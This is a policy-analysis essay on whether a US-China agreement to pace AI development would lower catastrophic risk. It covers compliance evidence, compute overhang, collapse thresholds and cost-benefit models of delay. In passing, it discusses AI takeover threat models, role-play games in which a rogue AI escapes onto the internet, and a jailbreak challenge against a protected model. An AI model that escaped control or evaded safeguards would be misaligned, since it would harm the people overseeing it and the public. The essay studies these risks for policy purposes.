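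Finke compares the same precedents and finds that AI could cause extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons could, and that limiting it would require economic sacrifice, as environmental treaties do. He thinks governments accepted unprecedented international nuclear inspectors because they were so afraid of nuclear war. If they came to fear AI as much, they might accept more intrusion than they would today. But his pessimistic assumption is that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. The treaty would then be very deep but weakly enforced, and Downs and colleagues found few deep treaties that lasted with weak enforcement.

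Who runs the agreement may matter too. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements made since the First World War. Its results suggest that deals between rival great powers did better when they set national limits and did not delegate authority to another body. This finding favours a direct deal between the United States and China over a large new institution, although 22 cases are too few to settle the question. It also fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's suggestion that a trusted third party could inspect without passing on secrets.

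### From changed behaviour to lower risk

Earlier treaties suggest that an AI agreement could have almost no effect on a government's behaviour, or could cut by about four-fifths the chance that the government does what the agreement forbids. The upper figure comes from a treaty with inspectors and real penalties, and hidden differences between countries may have inflated it. The evidence doesn't justify taking the midpoint.

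Even a large effect on each country might not lower the risk by much if one dangerous project is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose, again with an invented starting point, that every capable country has a 50% chance of running such a project without a treaty. Suppose also that a treaty cuts this to 8.6%, the same proportional reduction as in the matched nuclear data, and that countries decide independently. With two capable countries, the chance of at least one project falls from 75% to 16%. With ten, it falls only to 59%, from 99.9%. A few failures of an AI agreement might be more dangerous than a few failures of the NPT, because one more nuclear power didn't usually mean a nuclear war.

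The effect of earlier treaties on the probability of catastrophe can't be read directly from the record, because the catastrophes they were meant to prevent did not occur. If, for example, the NPT cut the risk of nuclear war from 3% a year to 1%, the chance of getting through the 56 years since 1970 without one would be 57% with the treaty and 18% without it. Peace would be only about three times as likely with the treaty, so the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the treaty lowered the risk, and no evidence about AI. Past treaties can help in judging whether the parties would keep an AI agreement, but the risks if they keep it, and if they don't, have to be estimated from other evidence.

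## Could an agreement raise the risk?

Past treaties that failed mostly did too little, but an agreement on AI could be worse than having none, because chips and ideas would pile up while it lasted and make any race after its collapse much faster. Even a 15% chance of such a collapse might cancel the agreement's whole benefit for someone who starts with a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe, though the chance might have to be almost 80% for someone who starts with a very high one. Both thresholds come from illustrative numbers.

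### Chips and ideas that pile up

An overhang is the stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up during a pause. The AI Futures Project itself warns that an international agreement would leave a lot of computing power unused for capability research, which could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's critique of Plan A, calls the overhang "dry tinder". He calculates from the plan's figures that the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.

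How much faster the race would then go depends on how much additional chips speed up research. Davidson uses a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in computing power, and attributes this figure to the AI Futures Project. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a lower guess of threefold, which is close to the square-root rule in Gan's model. The table shows the effect of both figures on a takeoff that would have lasted a year with the chips of 2030.

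| Deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of takeoff at Davidson's rate | Length of takeoff at Kokotajlo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4½ days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A commenter on Forethought's post points out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't shorten the week. To fit a year of progress into a day, developers would have to get around nearly every such delay at once, with no time to check their workarounds.

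Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and the governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could immediately start using all the forbidden ones. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a fast takeoff, and each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another was about to try.

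As a remedy, Plan A would put each side's data centres where the other could destroy them, with nearly all of America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. If the deal failed, each country would destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the chips they had at the start. Kokotajlo describes this arrangement as a fail-safe and says Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk. He also thinks it plausible that countries would fire missiles at each other's data centres even without it.

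Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the strikes, because they would lose their own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear powers hold back, but Plan A depends on governments striking despite that fear. They would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could quickly build new ones, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because its computing power would fall back from about half of America's to a tenth. The strikes also could not destroy the published algorithms.

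Davidson would rather start by limiting chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be far fewer chips available to fuel rapid AI progress, and governments could still add more later if they needed to, whereas scrapping existing factories would be very hard. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AI improved this way might reason in a form people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer.

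The safety research done during the pause works against the overhang. Suppose that a single developer faces a 75% risk at full speed, and that the deal collapses after three years of research at Gan's usual rate. The research alone would cut the cumulative hazard to about one twenty-second. Gan's model treats a faster sprint as no more dangerous than a slow one, but suppose instead that the hazard rises in proportion to speed. The risk after the collapse is then:

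- 79% if development goes 25 times as fast, as Davidson's rate implies for 2033
- 43% if it goes nine times as fast, as Kokotajlo's rate implies
- about 99%, even at Kokotajlo's rate, if research is only a third as productive

The overhang is therefore most dangerous when safety research is slow. This complicates the case for a long pause, because slow research is also one of the main reasons to want one.

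### How would the agreement end?

An overhang does the most harm if the limits disappear all at once, so the exit terms matter. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets out conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Countries have used withdrawal clauses in past arms treaties. The United States left the treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles in 2002, arguing that it hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. Japan ended the Washington naval treaty for every member by giving two years' notice, as the treaty allowed any member to do.

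The simplest way to end an agreement is on a fixed date, which everyone can verify. But the date arrives whether or not AI has become safe to develop, and Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal would use the remaining time to prepare for a race. He therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the compute limit, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

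A fixed end date has a serious weakness, because a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to run out. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Keeping the limit in force until the parties agreed to change it would avoid this problem, but Finke thinks governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

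Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, which would give the other parties time to prepare only if the departing government waited that long. By 2033 a takeoff might last two to six weeks, so a government that wanted to win would have a strong reason to start in secret and give notice later, if at all.

### Restraint on one side only

Rules that make the leading country's own AI safer can make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. Gan found this for a hazard cap, which limits monthly risk, and for an older-models rule, which limits the AI the leader can use in its research to models at least a certain number of months old.

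| Rule for the leader | Leader's risk if there were no rival | Global risk with a racing follower | Part due to the follower | Global risk if each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Older-models rule | 68% | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | – | 41% | 31 points | 86% |

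The ceiling raises the risk because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels with much less safety knowledge. In an unrestrained race, the follower is still at a fairly safe level when the leader finishes. Under the ceiling, the follower starts 12 months from catching up and at one point is only six weeks away. The ceiling lowers the leader's part of the global risk by 18 points but raises the follower's part by 34.

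Slowing the leader evenly has a similar limit. In Gan's model, American companies acting together with no foreign rival would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 6%. If a foreign follower were racing, they would lose the lead after about 14 months under that policy. The smallest constant share that keeps them ahead is 0.85%, which leaves a global risk of 72%. The best share is 2.5%, which leaves a risk of 57%, more than half of it from the follower.

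Domestic rules don't always backfire, as the last row of the table shows. The rule in that row spreads the delay over the whole takeoff period and greatly increases safety research. The results for the other two rules depend on the assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both countries. If each country instead stays dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, neither rule raises the global risk, partly because the risk from a race is already 99% and can hardly rise.

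The AI Futures Project suggests that American officials could also relax the ceiling if China sped up. This would help only if they noticed the change in time, because the trailing country gets closest when both countries' systems are most capable.

The better solution is to bind both countries, because a follower under the same limit couldn't race through the dangerous period while the leader waited. The AI Futures Project particularly wants to slow development late in the takeoff period, which is when slowing down alone does the most harm in Gan's model. An agreement would make a late slowdown much safer. But secret cheating would be dangerous, because the side that kept the agreement would be slowing down alone.

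### Would a pause waste safety research?

Researchers may be unable to make a future system safe until they have a similar one to study. Nora Belrose made an early version of this argument in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that alignment depends on feedback from real systems, so a pause would take away much of what researchers learn from.

In a July 2026 comment that thezvi quotes, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's advanced 2026 model Mythos safe if development had stopped in 2023. He thinks alignment has improved alongside capability and expects this to continue because customers want AI they can control.

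Thomas Larsen replied that Plan A pauses only at the level of the best human experts, so researchers would have much stronger systems to study. This largely answers Tabarrok's example, but his argument is a more serious objection to MIRI's treaty, which could confine researchers to roughly today's models for decades.

Experience since 2023 supports Belrose's premise better than her conclusion. Amodei describes the gain in research productivity that she would have expected, but he sees it as a reason to slow down now. Researchers also still have plenty to learn from existing models. In a test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Researchers could keep working on weaknesses like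 these throughout a pause.

In Gan's results, the risk after a pause depends heavily on how companies use the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety, the risk is 29%. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, the risk is 71%, only nine percentage points lower than in a race. Even that reduction depends on Gan's assumption that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

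If safety research does badly during a pause, the pause will probably achieve very little, unless the overhang or some other side effect makes things worse. Early in Gan's takeoff period, an extra month lowers the hazard as long as researchers learn at more than about 2% of the usual rate. Below that, the small danger from AI already in use outweighs what they learn. In an estimate, slow learning raises the risk that remains even if everyone keeps the agreement.

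The agreement's rules could also slow learning. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their safety research, so that nobody can pass off capability work as safety work. But it recognises that companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the systems that matter. It suggests starting with about 5% of computing power, letting auditors approve some secrecy, and raising the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement works.

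### War and concentrated power

An agreement that relies on the threat of force could cause a war. The danger is greatest if governments have only days to respond to a suspected breach, because they would have little time to check whether inspectors had made a mistake. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power's economy.

However, a race also carries a risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect capable states to threaten sabotage against any rival whose AI project seems to endanger their survival. Among the problems of building superintelligence, Kokotajlo ranks World War III behind only loss of control and concentration of power. An estimate of an agreement's effect should therefore count only the difference it makes to the risk of war. As an invented example, if the chance of a catastrophic war over AI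 were 3% with an agreement and 2% without one, the agreement would add one percentage point.

Enforcement could also give governments too much power at home. The writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but thinks its proposals would produce it and violate at least the spirit of American protections for speech and privacy. An agency that decides who may use large amounts of computing power could favour the government's friends and punish its critics.

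Some designs are easier to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project says limits based on risk assessments are more vulnerable to abuse than fixed shares of computing power, because it is hard to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Under Plan A, any of a few governments could halt large-scale AI for everyone, including itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers this much safer than letting a government cut off its opponents while exempting itself.

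Plan A also tries to spread power by helping companies in several countries catch up. Kokotajlo argues that a race concentrates power in the United States by default, where a president could nationalise the leading companies, or a chief executive with perfectly obedient superintelligence could take control of the government.

Davidson thinks spreading power has its own danger. Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in both chips and algorithms, so China would have a better chance of winning if the deal collapsed into a race. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still judges that Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of a global dictator.

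Lifland's estimates cover only misaligned takeover, so they leave all of this out. If a permanent world dictatorship counts as a catastrophe of similar scale, an analyst has to add its probability both with and without the agreement. The agreement's effect could then be larger or smaller, depending on whether such a dictatorship is more likely with the agreement or without it.

### Other dangers during the delay

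Waiting for safer AI also delays any protection it might give against other threats, the background hazards in Binder's model. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules). He expects these dangers to grow during a delay, and thinks waiting would start to do more harm than good after decades, not centuries.

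How much risk a delay adds depends on the yearly risk that advanced AI would remove. A ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe if that yearly risk is 0.1%, and almost ten points if it is 1%. These figures assume that advanced AI would remove the risk completely and at once, and that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe of its own.

One point of added risk is small compared with the 47 points that Lifland expects Plan A to remove. But for someone who puts the risk from AI at 1%, the same proportional cut would remove only about 0.6 points, less than the delay would add.

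An agreement could keep some of AI's benefits in the meantime. Plan A would use expert-level AI on medicine and other problems in the 2030s, well before anyone built superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would allow less, but it would still permit specialised medical AI.

### How likely must a collapse be?

All of these arguments fit into the earlier formula for an agreement that may fail, with one addition. Let b be the chance that the agreement collapses, and c the risk from side effects such as war, dictatorship and delay, minus any such risk that the agreement avoids. Then:

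**effect = P0 − [(1 − b) × P(kept) + b × P(fails)] − c**

An overhang raises P(fails), the risk after a collapse, and so does lopsided cheating. Wasted research raises P(kept). The agreement stops being worthwhile, as far as risk is concerned, when the chance of collapse reaches:

**b = (P0 − P(kept) − c) / (P(fails) − P(kept))**

Davidson points out that the overhang matters little to someone who already expects a fast takeoff with a 99% chance of extinction. It matters a lot to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects no fast takeoff unless the extra chips cause one. Take the second person, and suppose that the risk is 3% if the parties keep the agreement and 30% if it collapses, with side effects adding 3 points. These numbers, apart from Davidson's 10%, are invented:

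b = (10 − 3 − 3) / (30 − 3) = 4 / 27 = 15%

The next table changes one assumption at a time, and then gives a case with a much higher starting risk.

| Case | P0 | P(kept) | P(fails) | c | Chance of collapse that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting risk | 10% | 3% | 30% | 3 | 15% |
| No side effects | 10% | 3% | 30% | 0 | 26% |
| Safety research goes badly | 10% | 6% | 30% | 3 | 4% |
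| Governments destroy most of the new chips | 10% | 3% | 15% | 3 | 33% |
| High starting risk | 80% | 10% | 95% | 3 | 79% |

If the agreement has a 50% chance of collapse, it raises the risk by 9.5 points in the first case and lowers it by 24.5 points in the last. So two people can agree on the chance of collapse and still disagree about whether to sign.

Plan A gives about a 50% chance that its deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040. The b in this formula should be lower, because it covers only a collapse that releases the whole overhang, and a deal can degrade without starting a race. Governments might stop sharing research, for example, while still letting inspectors count chips. Nobody has published an estimate of how much lower b should be.

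## Is the reduction worth its cost?

An agreement that lowers the risk from AI would also delay any benefits of advanced AI, such as higher incomes and cures for diseases. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, a five-year delay would have to lower that risk by 0.4 to 9 percentage points to be worthwhile. The reduction needed depends mostly on whose lives count and how many people would die during the delay.

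### The price of a one-point risk

Economists usually price safety with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use roughly that figure. At that rate, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000).

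The economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount, so he builds a model in which people spend part of their income on safety for a decade and then either survive or don't. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

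**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V**

The share of GDP worth spending each year to reduce the risk can be estimated as η × δ × V, where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. Cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP every year.

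The best share of GDP to spend is much higher in Jones's main case, at 15.8% a year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones assumes that spending could remove up to half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk.

| Change to Jones's main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
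| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

The best share can also be zero if the risk is small or the spending achieves little. With a risk of 0.1%, for example, even the first dollar spent on safety brings less than a dollar of benefit. Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2% and the other inputs varying widely. The best share averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them.

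Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and considers only how much to spend on making it safer, so his percentages aren't estimates of what to spend on a treaty. The price of $100,000 per point is still useful, but only for small reductions in risk. At that price, the 47 points that Lifland expects Plan A to remove would be worth $4.7 million to each person, which hardly anyone could pay. For reductions that large, it is better to compare the two futures directly.

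### Growth against risk

Jones had made such a comparison a year earlier. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he considered AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. In one version, a planner chooses how long to run the AI while it carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when one more year of growth is no longer worth one more year of danger, which happens when:

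**value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / yearly risk**

If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10. Spreading $10 million over 40 remaining years makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption today, which is less than 10, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar means less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more dollars. The stopping date depends on how quickly this happens, and the table gives that date for these illustrative inputs.

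| Each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Planner stops after | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| as much as the previous doubling | 55 years | 42% |
| half as much | 7 years | 7% |
| a quarter as much | 4 years | 4% |

All three assumptions about well-being are common in economics, and Jones uses the middle one in his paper on spending. People who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether to accept a 4% or a 42% risk because they value wealth differently.

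The planner would accept a higher risk if AI also made people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about expected years would take up to a 50% risk of immediate death for a chance to have 80 left. Jones likewise found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

A technology may be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), whose work Jones summarises, show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are irreversible. In an invented example, a technology brings a gain of 3 if it is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, with a 20% chance of danger. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. If waiting reduces the gain by a tenth but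 reveals whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16. But if people could reverse the harm, leaving a loss of only 1, adopting now would be worth 2.2, slightly more than waiting.

This supports a pacing agreement more than a long halt, because governments can keep learning how dangerous the next step might be while development continues gradually. That knowledge helps only if they can still stop development once they have it.

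Companies can't be relied on to weigh this for everyone. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies in a large enough market race to build AGI even though reaching it makes them worse off on average. Binder found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept an even higher risk. The race between companies is therefore poor evidence that speed is worth the danger.

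### Deaths during the delay

Nick Bostrom's case against long delays is based on lives rather than income. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, he points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 310 million over five years. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

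Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then gives a longer expected life than never launching it if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

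Most proposed agreements would end someday, so the more relevant question is how long to wait. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]**

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m and n, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. Bostrom gives results for many other cases, including these:

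| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Different assumptions about how people value the future change these delays by a few years in most cases. The 9.4-year delay becomes 11.3 years if people discount future years by 3% annually, because the centuries that superintelligence might add then count for less. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each added year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

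The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a delay. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 205 million out of 8.2 billion, but Bostrom's own daily figure comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76%. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today would die decades from now, so a delay of a few years would lead to less than a third as many deaths as the formula implies.

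If the starting risk is 75% and researchers learn at the rate in Gan's model, Bostrom's method gives a best delay of about four years with his death rate and about five with the actual one. If researchers learn at a third of that rate, the best delays are about nine and twelve years. So if the risk is high enough, even Bostrom's approach, which tends to favour speed, supports a delay about as long as Plan A's, though not the many decades that MIRI's treaty might last.

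Bostrom would also put the pause later than most treaty proposals do. He favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He thinks the American and Chinese governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if their countries' projects were equally advanced at that point.

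His main worry about a strict global ban is that it might never end. A 10% chance of that would reduce the chance of a much longer life for people alive today by a tenth, in addition to the deaths during the planned delay. For a treaty that lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, this would be equivalent to adding 9 percentage points back to the risk.

The best delay also differs from person to person. People who are old or seriously ill may not live to see a late launch, and people in poverty have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom thinks the best delay would usually be shorter if governments gave extra weight to the worst off, as some ethical theories recommend.

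### Whose lives count?

Critics have mostly attacked the decision to count only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper reckless because it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95% risk of extinction for a chance of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

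Readers raised other objections in the comments on Bostrom's paper. Jan Kulveit argued that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. One reader thought that AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else with lives worse than death. Another asked why Bostrom hadn't given more weight to the chance that biotechnology would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

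Under this arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Most people would consider that plan monstrous, which suggests that they care about more than the average number of years lived.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view. He thinks it is one reasonable part of such a view, and closer to how governments behave than giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means the resulting delays are too short for anyone who cares even moderately about later generations.

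In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive. Ten years later, he estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects this approach and disputes the idea that the possibility of extinction sets AI apart from other policy questions.

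Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. In the United States alone, with about 340 million people, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 3.4 million lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $34 trillion, more than the country's annual GDP of about $29 trillion. The weight given to future generations matters more when deciding how long a delay should be, because the main argument for a short one is that people alive today would die during it.

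### What must a five-year delay achieve?

Each of these valuations gives a break-even point, the smallest reduction in risk that makes a five-year delay worthwhile. If the starting risk is 30% and AI would otherwise double everyone's consumption throughout those years, the delay costs an average American 5 × $56,000 = $280,000. That cost arises only in the 70% of futures without a catastrophe, so the expected cost is $196,000. At $100,000 per percentage point, the delay must lower the risk by about 2 points.

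Now count years of life instead, with Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans and the actual death rate. Launching immediately gives an expected 0.7 × 1,400 = 980 years. With a delay, people live 4.9 of the next five years on average, and 96.3% of them are still alive at the launch. The two options are equal when:

980 = 4.9 + 0.963 × (1 − new risk) × 1,400

The new risk is then 27.7%, so the delay must remove 2.3 points.

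The last row of the table includes future generations. It assumes that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, that the delay wastes five of those years, and that other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year until superintelligence removes those dangers.

| What counts | Needed if the risk is 10% | Needed if it is 30% | Needed if it is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost consumption, at $10 million per life | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
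| Years of life, with Bostrom's death rate | impossible | 8.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Years of life, with the actual death rate | 3.1 points | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Future generations | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

A high starting risk makes the delay easier to justify because there is more risk to remove and because people give up little by waiting for AI that would probably kill everyone. At a starting risk of 10%, most people would have received AI's benefits, and with Bostrom's death rate, even removing all of the risk wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay. In the last row, the other dangers during the delay account for almost all of its downside.

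Lifland puts the risk from a race at 75% and expects Plan A to remove 47 points of it, which is far more than any of these thresholds. The same proportional cut to a 10% risk would remove about 6.3 points, enough to justify a five-year delay in three of the four rows. But Plan A would delay superintelligence by about ten years, which raises the threshold at the actual death rate to 6.4 points. So someone who put the risk at 10% and counted only the lives of existing people would be almost indifferent to the plan.

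At a starting risk of 1%, a five-year delay that cuts the risk by the same proportion is clearly not worthwhile if only existing people count, but its benefits and harms roughly balance if future generations count too.

These thresholds are too high for a pacing agreement, because they assume that people get none of AI's benefits while they wait. Plan A would give people expert-level AI during the delay. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A projects that the economy will grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and that governments will later cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37 in this scenario, but a public dividend supports everyone. If anything like this happened, the lost income would be small. Most of the remaining loss would be deaths that superintelligence could prevent but expert-level AI couldn't.

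A halt at today's level of AI would cost much more. In the same interview, Kokotajlo estimated that AI able to automate the whole economy could earn around $40 trillion a year. Over five years, that is $200 trillion, or about $24,000 per person worldwide. This is an upper limit on the lost revenue, since companies would need years to build enough computers and replace existing ways of working.

### The chance of getting an agreement

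All of this assumes that governments reach an agreement. According to 80,000 Hours, AI Futures Project puts the chance of its Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives the range as 3% to 15%, possibly because it covers only Plan A itself. AI Futures Project therefore thinks its own plan probably won't happen, although it calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord also considers a treaty between the United States and China possible.

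The terms are one reason for doubt. China is unlikely to accept a deal that keeps it behind. Friedman argues that it would want access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make.

Kokotajlo thinks nobody can judge political feasibility well. He says officials in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. His group has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. Leaders often let the race continue until an AI escaped or something else frightened them, then tried to shut everything down, usually too late. About four exercises ended with an international agreement in force while a rogue AI was still loose on the internet.

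Players in a game don't have a real president's information or worries, so the share of games that ended this way isn't a forecast. The games do suggest that the chance of an agreement and its effect depend on each other. A disaster might make governments much more willing to sign, but it could also leave much less risk for the agreement to prevent.

Compared with a mixture of the alternatives, Plan A lowers the risk by about 36 points on Lifland's figures. Multiplying that by a 5% to 20% chance gives an expected reduction of 1.8 to 7.2 points. This is how much the possibility of such a deal lowers the overall risk. It overstates what any campaign achieves, because governments might reach a deal without it. The value of a campaign is closer to:

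**change in the chance of an agreement × (effect − break-even reduction)**

With a starting risk of 65% and a ten-year delay, the break-even reduction is about 2 points if existing lives count and people die at the actual rate. That leaves a net benefit of 34 points. A campaign that raised the chance of an agreement from 10% to 11% would be worth a reduction of 0.34 points, or almost $12 trillion to Americans alone at $34 trillion per point. Spending $5 billion on devices for checking compliance would pay for itself if it raised the chance of an agreement by about one in 230,000.

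For someone who starts at a 10% probability of catastrophe and counts only existing people, the reduction from Plan A is close to the break-even amount, so a campaign for it is worth little however likely it is to succeed. If the reduction is below the break-even amount, a more successful campaign does more harm.

Two people might both put the chance of an agreement at 10% but disagree about how much a campaign could change it. One might think governments will sign only after a disaster that no campaign can influence, while the other thinks the chance is low because hardly anyone has worked out terms that both countries could accept. Only the second person should expect much from diplomats and researchers working on those terms. If the first is right, it would be better to have inspectors and devices ready, so that governments could reach a working agreement during a brief period of alarm.

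### What uncertain numbers do to the average

An expected value is an average over all the possibilities, so a few extreme ones can dominate it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign might raise the chance of an agreement by 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percentage point, and that the agreement might lower the risk of catastrophe by a net 1, 10 or 50 points. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median reduction in risk is 0.01 points, but the average is 0.075. Almost three-quarters of that average comes from the combination of the two highest values.

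Multiplying the middle estimates would therefore undervalue the campaign. But the average depends most on the largest possible benefit, for which there is usually the least evidence. Lowering that benefit from 50 points to 20 would cut the average by about half without changing the median.

The average also depends on how the inputs are correlated. If governments are easiest to persuade when AI is most dangerous, the high values tend to occur together. In the extreme case where they always do, the average in this example rises from 0.075 to 0.17 points. If governments can be persuaded only when it is too late for an agreement to help, the high values never occur together and the average falls.

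Uncertainty about a campaign's effect can also hide a chance of harm. Suppose the same campaign has a 5% chance of lowering the risk by 1 point and a 10% chance of backfiring and raising it by 0.5 points. The expected effect is zero, so a small error in either probability could change whether the campaign is worthwhile. In such a case, finding out what makes a campaign backfire is more useful than calculating the average more precisely.

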